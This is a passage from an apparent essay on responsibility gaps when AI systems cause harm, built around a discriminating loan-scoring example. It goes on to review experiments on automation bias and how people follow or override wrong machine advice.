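One of Sparrow's remarks does apply to the bank. He accepted that human approval of every attack would avoid his problem for a time, but he noticed that a version of it can remain even then. Engineers were developing displays in which software interprets a fighter aircraft's sensor data and shows the pilot icons for friend and foe. The pilot decides whether to fire, but if an icon is wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot is responsible for the result. The loan officer also makes the final decision, and she depends on a risk score in much the same way.

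### What can be missing

Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, argues that a gap exists when our firm intuitions about a case require more responsibility than the leading theories let us assign to anyone. On this definition a gap can be partial. The bank's manager, for example, might deserve some blame, but less than the harm seems to warrant. There is no gap when a storm destroys a house despite every reasonable precaution, because nobody can reasonably expect to find a culprit.

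The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich offers a stricter test, which Da Silva finds plausible. A responsibility gap exists only if something with at least minimal agency did the harm, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who did the same thing would have been responsible. The loan case arguably meets the last condition, since a loan officer who turned people down because of where they lived, knowing whom this would exclude, would deserve blame. It is less clear whether the software has even minimal agency. If it doesn't, there is no gap by this test, and the bank simply refused the loans using a faulty tool.

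John Danaher wrote in 2016 about a different problem, the retribution gap, in which people want someone punished but there is no fitting person to punish. Da Silva distinguishes this from the responsibility gap, because an unsatisfied wish to punish does not settle whether anyone deserves blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) cites Danaher's warning that the wish may encourage people to look for a scapegoat.

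Santoni de Sio and Mecacci themselves think that "responsibility gap" covers at least four problems:

- In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame for a harm. This is the gap that Matthias described.
- In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their own decisions to those affected. The loan officer cannot tell a refused applicant why his score was low.
- In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body. This could happen if the lender were a state agency and a private contractor had designed the software and kept its workings secret.
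- In an active responsibility gap, people who build or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. The bank's manager may sincerely believe that his only job is to clear applications quickly.

They add that learning software is only one of the causes. Large organisations produced culpability gaps long before it existed, because so many people contributed to each result. Da Silva doubts that the four gaps belong under one name, since they have different causes and need different solutions. For example, if the bank printed reasons beside every score, the officer could explain more to applicants, but nobody would be more or less to blame for the refusals.

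### Whether anyone at the bank deserves blame

Many philosophers reject Matthias's fifth step, that for some harms nobody has enough knowledge and control. Da Silva reports that Königs calls the responsibility gap a "philosophical mirage". Königs thinks that when AI does harm, its developers or users have been reckless or malicious. Ezio Di Nucci argues that whoever delegates a task to a machine stays responsible for the outcome. On his view, if a hospital has software run a lottery for scarce equipment, the staff are as responsible for the result as if they had allocated the equipment by throwing darts at a board.

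*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) answers that the lottery software only carries out a decision that people have already made. A radiologist consults a diagnostic system for help in making the decision. The loan software also helps determine the decision, so delegation alone does not settle who is to blame. To test Königs's claim, we have to apply the control and knowledge conditions to each party.

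The officer can reject any recommendation, but in two minutes she can confirm little more than a few figures. Her lack of knowledge is a better excuse. Each of the four wrongful refusals looks like an ordinary refusal of someone with a poor score. The discrimination shows up only when someone compares many files and knows the applicants' origins, and she has no such information, so she does not deserve blame for the pattern. If she had noticed that the software kept turning down people from one district and had said nothing, she would deserve some blame.

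According to Buddeberg, a "human in the loop", someone who reviews a machine's proposals before they take effect, must be able to follow the proposals, know the system well enough, be able to weigh the moral and legal considerations, and be free enough from time pressure to review each case properly. The officer does not have the time, and the manager, who set the target of 200, knows it, so he cannot claim that he relied on her to find subtle faults. He could also have asked for monthly figures on refusals by district. If he never thought to ask, his ignorance is no better an excuse than that of John, who started the treadmill because he had thrown away the instruction booklet.

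The firm has more control than anyone else. It chose the software, can audit it or switch it off, and holds all the files. But a firm is not a person, and perhaps nobody inside it had all this control and knowledge. An example that Da Silva takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, adapted here, shows how this can happen. Suppose three directors agreed to buy the software if a majority found it accurate, a majority found it fair and a majority found it secure. Each director doubted a different one of the three. Every condition passed by two votes to one, so the firm bought software that each director alone would have rejected. Pettit's solution is to hold the firm itself responsible, though the directors also seem open to blame for agreeing to decide in that way.

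The developer chose to sell software that keeps learning after the sale. It could not foresee this particular pattern, but it could foresee that the software might come to behave differently than it did in testing. If the developer warned the bank of this, then on Sparrow's reasoning responsibility passes to the bank. Otherwise, the developer is to blame for failing to warn it. Matthias allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for not disclosing a machine's dangers, although he treats this as a separate question.

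So Königs seems to be right about this bank. The manager, the firm and perhaps the developer took a risk that they could have recognised and reduced.

A more careful bank is harder to fault. Suppose the developer discloses the risk of drift, the bank employs enough officers to review each file properly, and it audits refusals every three months. The pattern appears ten working days before an audit. The audit discovers it, but by then 40 people have wrongly been refused loans. Everyone took reasonable care, so in this case Matthias's conclusion seems correct about blame.

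### Whether a gap in blame is a problem

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that AI will sometimes do harm for which nobody is culpable, but they deny that this is new or that we need to worry about it. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci report, Simpson and Müller compare such cases to bridges, which occasionally collapse even though everyone took all reasonable precautions. They argue that a society must reduce the total risk from a technology and minimise the risk to each person involved. If it does both and keeps failures as low as is technically feasible, they think the remaining accidents do nobody an injustice.

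The obligation to each person matters a great deal at the first bank. Suppose that before it bought the software, its officers wrongly refused ten of every 200 applicants, spread evenly, so that everyone ran a 5 per cent risk. The software cut the ten to six, but four of those six are among the minority's 20 applicants, who now run a 20 per cent risk. The other two are among the remaining 180, whose risk is about 1 per cent. On Simpson and Müller's standard, the fall in total errors is not enough to make the software a success, because the minority's risk has quadrupled.

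Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this account restates the difficulty. Engineers know what counts as reasonable care for a bridge, but people still argue about what counts as reasonable care for a system whose behaviour emerges in use and depends on manufacturers, programmers and users. The objection is good as long as such standards of care are missing, but it doesn't show that a troubling gap would remain once they existed.

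In 2025 Demirtas defended a similar position, that the gap is not new, is inevitable and is unproblematic. The first claim is easy to support. Nearly 200 people drowned when a ferry sank in the English Channel in 1987, and the official inquiry found the company very careless, but the courts found no one seriously enough at fault. The case also shows that an old gap can still matter a great deal to the bereaved.

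Danaher has since argued that some responsibility gaps are desirable. When every option will wrong somebody, as when two patients need one intensive-care bed, he thinks it can be better to leave the choice to a machine, partly because a machine feels no anguish. This argument may sometimes hold for the bed, but it does not apply to the bank, which could have given the loans to people who were able to repay them.

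### Too many responsible people

Another way to resist Matthias's conclusion is to look beyond blame. Tigard (2021) argues that other practices, such as giving reasons to the people affected, can deal with some cases that look like gaps. Kasar (2025) holds that AI creates a problem about responsibility, but not a gap. Kiener goes furthest, arguing in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that when AI does harm, there are usually too many responsible people.

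On Kiener's account, a person is morally answerable for a harm if she caused it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type, even if she was not at fault. His main example is Bernard Williams's story of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver doesn't deserve blame, but he would show contempt for the child's parents if he dismissed the death as an accident that had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the driver owes them an account of what he did and an acknowledgement of his part in the death, even if he can only say that he did his best and failed.

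Kiener extends this to cases with several causes. Carol designs a self-driving car that speeds up when its sensors detect a clear road, but it sometimes mistakes a short gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits new tyres that save fuel but grip badly on wet roads. One foggy day the car speeds up and skids, and neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash. One person's responsibility doesn't shrink when others share it, so someone can be fully responsible without being solely responsible.

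At the careful bank, each wrongful refusal required a recommendation and a signature. The officers, the managers and the developer's engineers all contributed to it, and all had some duty to guard against discrimination. On Kiener's account, they are all answerable to the 40 applicants. In practice, each of them may refer an applicant to the next. Kiener suggests that it may be right to approach those with the greatest responsibility first, but admits that philosophers disagree about how to measure responsibility when several causes combine.

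Kiener does not present his argument as conclusive, and David Shoemaker denies that the lorry driver is answerable, because the accident did not reflect any judgement of the driver's. Still, Kiener's view of the driver's duties is convincing, and it undermines part of Matthias's conclusion. Matthias holds that one form of responsibility is being able to explain one's intentions and beliefs when asked, and Kiener gives good reason to think that people can owe an explanation for harm they could not control. Kiener's argument does not undermine Matthias's conclusion about blame, since closing a gap in answerability can leave a gap in blame open, as Da Silva points out. That gap may not matter much for the 40 applicants, who should probably get an explanation, an apology and a loan from people who did nothing wrong.

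### The moral crumple zone

The opposite danger is that the wrong person gets blamed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and so protects the passengers. In Elish's comparison, a human operator who had little control over a failure takes the blame for it, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

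The loan officer is easy for the bank to blame. When the audit becomes public, the bank can truthfully say that a trained employee reviewed and approved every refusal. It can dismiss her and send her colleagues on a course while keeping the software and the target of 200.

A gap can make this more likely. If people want to punish someone and cannot find anyone who deserves it, the employee who signed is the easiest person to blame. Sparrow saw the same danger in his own example. Holding the commanding officer responsible would satisfy the demand that somebody be responsible for the deaths, but it might punish the officer for something he could not control. Experiments and surveys can test whether people really do blame the nearest human, and accident reports and court cases show how blame has been assigned in practice.

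We can tell whether someone is a crumple zone by comparing what others blame her for with what she could have changed. The officer could have read some files more carefully, and she may owe applicants an explanation of how she worked, but she couldn't have changed the software, the target or the lack of audits. A firm that adds a human reviewer without giving her time or information may therefore protect itself more than it protects its customers.

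### Meaningful human control

Proposals for closing the gap have to avoid creating crumple zones. One widely discussed proposal is meaningful human control, for which Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions in 2018. The tracking condition requires a system to do what the relevant human reasons support and to change its behaviour when those reasons change. The tracing condition requires that its behaviour be traceable to at least one person who understands how the system works and why its actions matter morally.

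The loan software fails the tracking condition. The bank's proper reason for refusing a loan is that the applicant is unlikely to repay it, and the bank also has a strong reason not to treat people worse because of their origin. The software responded to postcodes and spending habits even where these had nothing to do with repayment. It also had little chance of correcting its errors, because applicants who were refused a loan could not show that they would have repaid it.

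It probably fails the tracing condition too. The developer's engineers understand the software but may know little about lending in that city, while the manager knows lending but not the software. The officer has had no training in how the software works. The bank could meet the condition by training someone in both lending and the software and giving her the authority to stop the system.

The two conditions explain why having a person approve 200 recommendations a day is not control. They also imply that a system could be under meaningful human control without anyone approving its individual decisions, if it followed the right reasons and someone understood it well enough. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend designing whole organisations with these conditions in mind, because they think technical fixes or new laws alone leave some of their four gaps open.

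However, someone must first decide which human reasons are relevant. Software that maximised the bank's profit would follow its shareholders' reasons closely and might still discriminate. Buddeberg argues that if nobody can see why a system reached a conclusion any longer, a human overseer cannot justify the conclusion and can at best explain why people used the system. The careful bank might also satisfy both conditions reasonably well and still wrongly refuse 40 people before its audit. Meaningful human control is mainly a standard of design. It can prevent many gaps, but we still need another way to decide what to do about harm that occurs in spite of it.

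### Taking responsibility voluntarily

Lang and colleagues describe a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant, while a diagnostic system with a better record than his own reports that it is benign. He has disagreed with the system before and been wrong, so he defers to it. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies. Lang and colleagues think that part of the responsibility for the death belongs to nobody, and that the people involved should voluntarily take it on.

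One proposal is to divide the responsibility. Programmers and their companies would be responsible for anticipating where the system will make mistakes and preventing it from repeating them. Clinicians and hospitals would explain the system's recommendations to patients as well as they can and answer for past harm. The justification is that everyone involved chose to build or use a system whose reasoning nobody can inspect, and knew that it would sometimes be wrong.

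Lang and colleagues say that someone who refuses to do this acts wrongly but does not deserve blame. They take this idea from the philosopher Shlomo Cohen, who uses the term "forced supererogation" for situations where the only choices are to do something especially admirable or something wrong but blameless.

They leave open whether the proposal suits other fields, though they think it may work in organisations with a clear structure. Under the proposal, the careful bank would apologise to the 40 applicants, reconsider their loans and pay for their losses, while the developer would find out what went wrong and correct it. This seems decent, but it is less clear that anyone would thereby take on blame. Da Silva describes a dilemma that Kiener raised about chief executives and commanders who accept responsibility for a harm. If they don't deserve blame, accepting it doesn't change that, and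 if they do, there was no responsibility gap. David Enoch also thinks that people cannot choose to accept blame. It is safer to say that the bank takes on duties to explain, apologise and compensate.

The proposal by Lang and colleagues is in tension with their own argument that anyone who chooses an opaque system is "culpably ignorant". If so, those people deserve some blame for the choice, and part of the responsibility they take on is already theirs.

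The greatest practical difficulty is that taking responsibility is voluntary. A large company may decline, while a junior employee may feel she has to agree when her manager asks her to say the harm was her fault. She would then become a moral crumple zone, apparently with her own consent. Matthias now emphasises power. He told The Irish Times (2023) that nobody will close the responsibility gap without confronting the biggest technology firms and people rich enough to disregard the rules. Legal liability does not depend on anyone's willingness to accept it. Da Silva notes that it does not settle who is morally responsible, but an applicant who has lost money may care more about getting it back than about that question.

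### Shared responsibility

Some of the harm at the bank had causes outside it, which even a complete list of its staff's mistakes would leave out. Postcodes correlate with ethnic origin partly because of where people could afford to live and who would lend to them in the past. Other banks may hold similar records, and their software may learn similar patterns.

Buddeberg argues that responsibility for AI must therefore include more than liability for particular damage. She draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who wrote about factories where workers are exploited in ways that no single buyer or employer could end. Young held that everyone who takes part in such a process shares responsibility for changing it, according to their position and power. She included the victims, who have the strongest motive and often know things others don't. For instance, refused applicants who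 compared their letters might notice a pattern months before the audit, though they would need help from more powerful people to act on it.

This kind of responsibility is forward-looking, so we cannot use it to decide who deserves blame for last year's refusals, and Buddeberg does not mean it to replace individual responsibility. There is also a risk that when everyone shares a task, nobody does it. Karl-Otto Apel, the other philosopher she relies on, has a partial answer. He thought that people are jointly responsible for discovering problems and for making sure that someone is assigned to solve them. At the bank, this means deciding before the software goes into use who will check refusals for discrimination, how often, and who can switch the software off. If the person assigned to check has the time, data and authority to do so but neglects it, she meets the control and knowledge conditions,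 and it is fair to blame her.

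## Experiments on whether people follow wrong machine advice

Whether it is fair to blame a reviewer for approving a machine's mistake depends partly on how people usually behave in her position. If almost anyone with the same software and the same amount of time would have approved it, the fault probably lies with how the work was set up. Psychologists test how people behave in this position by giving them advice they know is wrong and recording who follows it.

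### Measuring reliance

In the usual experiment, a participant answers a problem on her own, sees the machine's answer, and then gives a final answer. The researchers make the machine's answer wrong on some problems and don't tell her which ones. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed asked for an answer both before and after the advice.

The first answer matters because people can agree with a machine without relying on it. Suppose a doctor and a software program each decide whether 100 scans show a clot. The doctor gets 70 right and the software gets 80 right. Both are right on 60 scans, only the doctor is right on ten, only the software is right on 20, and both are wrong on ten. Even if the doctor never looks at the software's answers, hers will match 70 of them, including ten of its 20 mistakes. A researcher who saw only her final answers might conclude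 that she overrelied on the software half the times it was wrong.

The 30 scans on which they disagree are more informative. Four things can happen on them:

| Her first answer | Software's answer | Her final answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | She accepts a correction |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | She resists a mistake |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |

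In 2023 Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures based on these cases. Relative AI reliance is the share of available corrections that a person accepts, and relative self-reliance is the share of misleading answers that the person resists. If the doctor accepts 15 of the 20 corrections and resists 7 of the 10 mistakes, she scores 75 per cent on the first measure and 70 per cent on the second. She also gets 82 scans right, more than either she or the software would alone. Ten of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed take this approach. Ten others compare only the final answer with the advice, so the two groups' figures for overreliance measure different things.

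When the answers are numbers, researchers often calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice divided by how far her first guess was from it. Someone who guesses 60, hears 100 and settles on 70 has moved 10 out of a possible 40, a weight of 0.25. If her first guess had been 100, the weight would be undefined, so this measure also requires the first guess to differ from the advice.

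A drawback of asking for a first answer is that it makes people think about the problem before they see the advice, whereas software at work often shows its answer immediately. Some researchers therefore leave out the first answer and compare people who get the machine's advice with people who don't. This comparison shows how much the advice changed the group's accuracy, but not which people changed their minds.

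### Early experiments

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had participants monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Participants with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse on the monitoring task than those without one. They tended to miss events that the aid failed to announce (errors of omission) and to follow its wrong recommendations even though their training and the other instruments contradicted them (errors of commission). Both kinds of error are signs of automation bias, the tendency to favour automated output over other evidence, including one's own observation. The emergency doctor who overlooked a clot because her software reported none made something close to an error of omission.

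Paul Robinette and colleagues reported an extreme case in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016). A robot guided participants through a building, and for half of them it navigated badly. Minutes later the researchers set off a fire alarm and released artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot rather than leaving the way they had come in. In smaller follow-up trials, the robot pointed people to a dark room with no visible exit, and most still did not leave by the way they had entered. Participants may have suspected that a university would not put them in real danger, so the experiment is weak evidence of what people would do in a real fire.

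Those participants had watched the robot fail and followed it anyway. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported the opposite reaction in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Their participants chose whether to stake money on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model make mistakes were less willing to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person. But Logg, Minson and Moore, in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), found that people gave more weight to numerical advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

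These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues showed that people are less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, while Logg and colleagues mostly studied people who had seen no mistakes. The preference for algorithms that Logg and colleagues found also weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters gave algorithms less weight than lay people did, which made their own forecasts less accurate. People seem to have no general attitude to machines that would predict how they respond to a particular answer.

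### Wrong answers from a chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), who coined the phrase "cognitive surrender", ran three experiments with 1,372 people for *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Participants answered reasoning questions whose obvious answer is wrong. In a famous example of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot beside each question. A hidden instruction made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the obvious wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

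In the first experiment, 121 people answered without a chatbot and got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. The 238 people who had one got 71.0 per cent right when its answer was correct and 31.5 per cent right when it was wrong. So correct advice raised accuracy by 25 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 14. The experiment randomly assigned who had the chatbot and when it was wrong, so these differences are good evidence that the advice changed people's answers.

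People opened the chat on about half of the questions. When they did and the chatbot was wrong, they followed it 80 per cent of the time. Many would have given the same wrong answers anyway, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that tempt people who have no chatbot. Shaw and Nave did not ask participants for a first answer, so the 80 per cent includes these people. If wrong advice affected only people who opened the chat, the whole 14-point drop in accuracy came from the 53 per cent of questions on which they did, and accuracy on those questions fell by about 27 points. By this rough calculation, of every 100 people who opened the chat and found a wrong answer, 80 gave that answer, but the chatbot caused only about 27 of the mistakes.

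Shaw and Nave distinguish cognitive surrender, which involves minimal scrutiny, from cognitive offloading, in which a person uses a tool for part of a task but keeps thinking, as with a calculator. Across the three experiments, they classified 73 per cent of responses to wrong advice as surrender because the person gave the chatbot's answer, and 20 per cent as offloading because the person rejected the advice and answered correctly. In the other 7 per cent, people rejected the advice but were still wrong. Because this classification depends only on the answers, it treats someone who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing the same as someone who copied the answer without reading the explanation. The 73 per cent figure therefore probably overestimates how often people stopped thinking.

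Participants who expressed more trust in AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to. The trust result conflicts with that of an experiment Lee and See described, in which people with a complacent attitude to automation caught more of its failures. But Shaw and Nave measured trust after the questions, so using the chatbot may have affected participants' trust.

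Training in the use of AI does not seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half were offered the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

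The physicians with unaltered advice got their first-choice diagnosis right in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for those whose advice contained errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 18 percentage points. If these averages cover all six cases, and the two groups did equally well on the three where both had sound advice, the unadjusted gap on the other three was about 29 points.

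All the physicians had access to ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether those who saw the errors would have done better without it. The trial was also small. Its published results include 44 participants, six fewer than its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists, possibly because some dropped out. Still, the gap is large for people who had just learned to question AI, and researchers have since tested a nudge to make such physicians check more carefully.

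### Time pressure, pay and feedback

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people, about half had 30 seconds for each question and the others had no limit. Everyone could use the chatbot except on one question, which served as a baseline. The time limit reduced accuracy on that question from 47 to 33 per cent, and on the other questions from 52 to 39 per cent. Part of the drop occurred because running out of time counted as a wrong answer.

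The time limit did not clearly make people less critical of the chatbot's advice. Those who opened the chat followed wrong advice 72 per cent of the time under pressure and 75 per cent of the time without it. Under pressure, people who used the chatbot at least twice were right 71 per cent of the time when its advice was correct and 12 per cent of the time when its advice was wrong. Hurried people are more likely to be wrong on their own, so they have more to gain from correct advice and less to lose from wrong advice.

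The third experiment, with 450 people, tested pay and feedback together. Some participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer, plus entry into a $20 lottery, and learned after each question whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for people who received neither pay nor feedback, and followed correct advice slightly more often. They still followed most of the wrong answers, even though the feedback gave them a chance to notice that the chatbot was often wrong.

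Shaw and Nave think that pay and feedback prompted people to check the chatbot's answers. Another explanation is that people thought harder about every question. Pay and feedback raised accuracy from 42 to 64 per cent on the baseline question, where nobody had a chatbot, and from 31 to 46 per cent when the chatbot was wrong. Compared with these baselines, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 12 points among participants without pay or feedback and by about 19 points among those who had both. With the chatbot available, participants with pay and feedback got 63 per cent right overall, almost the same as without it. Each person answered only one baseline question, so these comparisons are rough, but they give little reason to think that pay and feedback protected people against wrong advice in particular.

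### Confidence and the willingness to say "I don't know"

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 per cent on average, compared with 65 per cent for people without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. This matters at work because a doctor who feels sure probably won't order a second test.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on whether people still admit uncertainty when a machine offers an answer. The researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always leave the answer blank or say that they didn't know. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, so the chatbot they used,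 Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

In the first experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, people without a chatbot declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, and people who could consult one declined 6 per cent. The chatbot sometimes failed to respond, so the second experiment used recorded wrong answers. The share of questions people declined fell from 44 per cent without the chatbot to 3 per cent with it. In the last experiment the advice appeared automatically, and the share fell from 35 to 1 per cent. When people rated their confidence from 0 to 100, the average was 30 without the chatbot and 76 with it.

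When no money was at stake, people without the chatbot got 27.5 per cent of the questions right and people with it got 9.2 per cent. So the chatbot's answers replaced some that people would have got right on their own, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge.

In three of the experiments, some participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing if they declined. Under this rule, people should answer only if they think they are more likely to be right than wrong. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot declined only 2 per cent of the questions and got 17 per cent right, which works out at a loss of about 38 cents over the six questions. People without it lost about eight cents. In the next experiment, when the researchers repeated the payment rule before every question, people asked for advice less often. But they still declined only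 8 per cent of the questions with the chatbot, compared with 41 per cent without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool cannot explain these results, because the advice was usually wrong. This does not follow, since whether delegation is sensible depends on what a person has reason to believe about her adviser. Many participants had probably found chatbots reliable on ordinary questions, and the experiments gave them little sign that this one was poor on film details. Someone who doesn't know an answer has a reason to stop saying so once she hears one from a source she has reason to think reliable. Some newer systems would have deserved more confidence. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest question but often got the others right.

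The results are still a warning to organisations that expect staff to report uncertainty, because a loan officer who sees a score for every applicant may seldom feel that she lacks a basis for her decision.

### People who reject good advice

People can also make too little use of AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues report a randomised trial of 50 American physicians, half of whom could use GPT-4 along with their usual reference sources. The median score on written cases was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored considerably higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had GPT-4 may have rejected good advice, but some may never have seen its best answers, because they wrote their own prompts, whereas the researchers wrote those used to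 test GPT-4 alone.

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) followed each decision more closely in *AI, Take the Wheel*. They organised quiz tournaments for 23 experienced players in nine teams, and each team picked two AI teammates for every round. On the bonus questions, a team agreed on its own answer, saw each AI system's answer with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer. Nobody planted errors in the advice, but the question writers deliberately included subjects that are hard for AI systems. The teams' first answers were right 43 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for an AI teammate picked at random and 82 per cent for the teams' final answers.

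When a team was wrong and could have adopted a correct AI answer, it failed to do so 3.9 per cent of the time (underreliance). When it was right at first, it switched to a wrong AI answer 1.7 per cent of the time (overreliance). The difference between these rates is uncertain. There were 1,440 decisions, so the rates represent at most about 56 and 24 mistakes, and Gor and colleagues report no test of the difference in their main analysis. The overreliance rate also covers all the questions that a team got right at first, including those where both AI systems agreed with it and could not have misled it. When both systems gave the same wrong answer, overreliance rose above 10 per cent. When one of them repeated the team's own wrong answer, underreliance rose to 64.5 per cent.

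Quiz players may be unusually good at resisting wrong answers, because they know the subject, discuss their answers with each other and learn as they play which systems make mistakes. When the two AI systems disagreed, the rate at which teams chose the right one rose from 27 to 75 per cent as they played. But when teams had no answer of their own, or little confidence in the one they had, they adopted an AI answer 96 per cent of the time, and it was right in 73 per cent of those cases. The film-quiz participants behaved similarly, but their adviser was almost always wrong.

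Players could still lose patience with a machine after a conspicuous mistake. In another part of the game, the AI systems could answer on their own unless their team muted them. One answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 per cent confidence when the correct answer was Christ, and its team immediately muted it for the rest of the game. Muting was usually a good decision, even though it looks like algorithm aversion. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting AI systems than they would have by leaving them on.

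### Advice that fits a stereotype

People who reject some of a machine's advice may reject the wrong part. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether people follow advice more readily when it matches their stereotypes of a group, which they called selective adherence. In an experiment with 904 people in the Netherlands, participants did follow such advice more often.

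In the third of their three experiments, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants and did not find selective adherence. The experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities had checked childcare benefit claims using an algorithm that produced discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the experiment could not test it, and officials may never have shown selective adherence, even before the scandal. The evidence for it therefore comes from members of the public, and it remains uncertain whether officials behave this way.

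If some people correct only the mistakes that don't fit their stereotypes, their overrides could hide discrimination. At the bank that lent with too little checking, the software wrongly refused four minority applicants and two others each day. An officer who corrected only the two mistakes about non-minority applicants would reduce the errors by a third, but everyone still wrongly refused would belong to the minority. A manager who saw only her number of successful overrides might think she was doing well.

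Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert, and participants were not significantly more likely to follow the algorithm. The chatbot experiments by Shaw and Nave, Marcoccia and colleagues, and Qazi and colleagues had no human adviser for comparison. They show that people follow wrong advice from a machine, but people might follow wrong advice from a confident colleague just as readily. It is therefore unclear how much of this is automation bias and how much is a general willingness to take advice.

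### How often the machine is wrong

Shaw and Nave made about half of the chatbot's answers wrong, and Qazi and colleagues put errors into half of the cases for one group. Almost all of the film advice was wrong. Few employers would knowingly buy a system that failed so often, so the total damage in these experiments is weak evidence of how much damage a typical system does.

Shaw and Nave's figures show how much the error rate matters. In their first experiment, correct advice raised accuracy by 25 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 14. If these effects were the same at any error rate, people would do better with the chatbot than alone as long as it was right more than about 36 per cent of the time. With a chatbot that was right 95 per cent of the time, they would answer about 69 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 46 per cent alone. For the participants with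 pay and feedback, who did better unaided, the chatbot would have to be right slightly more than half the time to help.

A person can also follow wrong advice for good reasons. The track-record argument for pre-emption implies that a doctor should accept all her software's answers if it is more accurate than she is and she can't tell which answers are mistaken. If she did so in an experiment that planted errors, she would score 100 per cent for overreliance. The score would accurately describe her behaviour, but it would not show that she had reasoned badly.

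Whether people can be excused for following wrong advice therefore depends largely on whether they could have detected the error. Skitka and colleagues' participants had instruments that contradicted the aid and that they knew were reliable, so following the aid is hard to defend. Someone who doubts the chatbot's answer to the bat-and-ball question can check it with simple arithmetic. The physicians in Pakistan could consult other diagnostic sources, though they had limited time. The film-quiz participants could compare the advice only with their own memories, so their reliance is the easiest to excuse.

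Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, object more generally to judging clinical AI by trust, reliance and performance on the AI's own task. They argue that these measures often fail to capture when the AI is useful to clinicians. For example, the emergency doctor has to decide whether to send her patient home, and whether the scan shows a clot is only one of the things she needs to know. Even a perfect score for appropriate reliance on the software would not show that she makes that decision well.

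Researchers plant errors partly because natural ones take too long to appear. If software is wrong on 2 per cent of scans, a doctor has to read about 500 to see ten mistakes, whereas participants in the chatbot experiments answered six or seven questions each. But someone who reads 500 scans, nearly all with correct advice, may pay less attention to the last hundred than to the first. Bainbridge expected the same of operators who watch displays where little happens. Experiments with frequent planted errors may therefore exaggerate how often machine advice harms people but underestimate how likely a person is to miss any one mistake.

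## Experiments on whether human checking improves the result

Someone who checks a machine's answers will reject some that are wrong and some that are right. The number of mistakes she catches therefore doesn't show whether she improves the result.

### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose a task has two possible answers, such as "clot" and "no clot", and the machine is right with probability *a*. A person overrides a share *w* of its right answers and a share *c* of its wrong ones. With only two answers, overriding a wrong one always gives the right one, so the team's accuracy is

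*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

If she accepted everything, the accuracy would be *a*. Checking therefore improves accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *aw*, that is, if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces.

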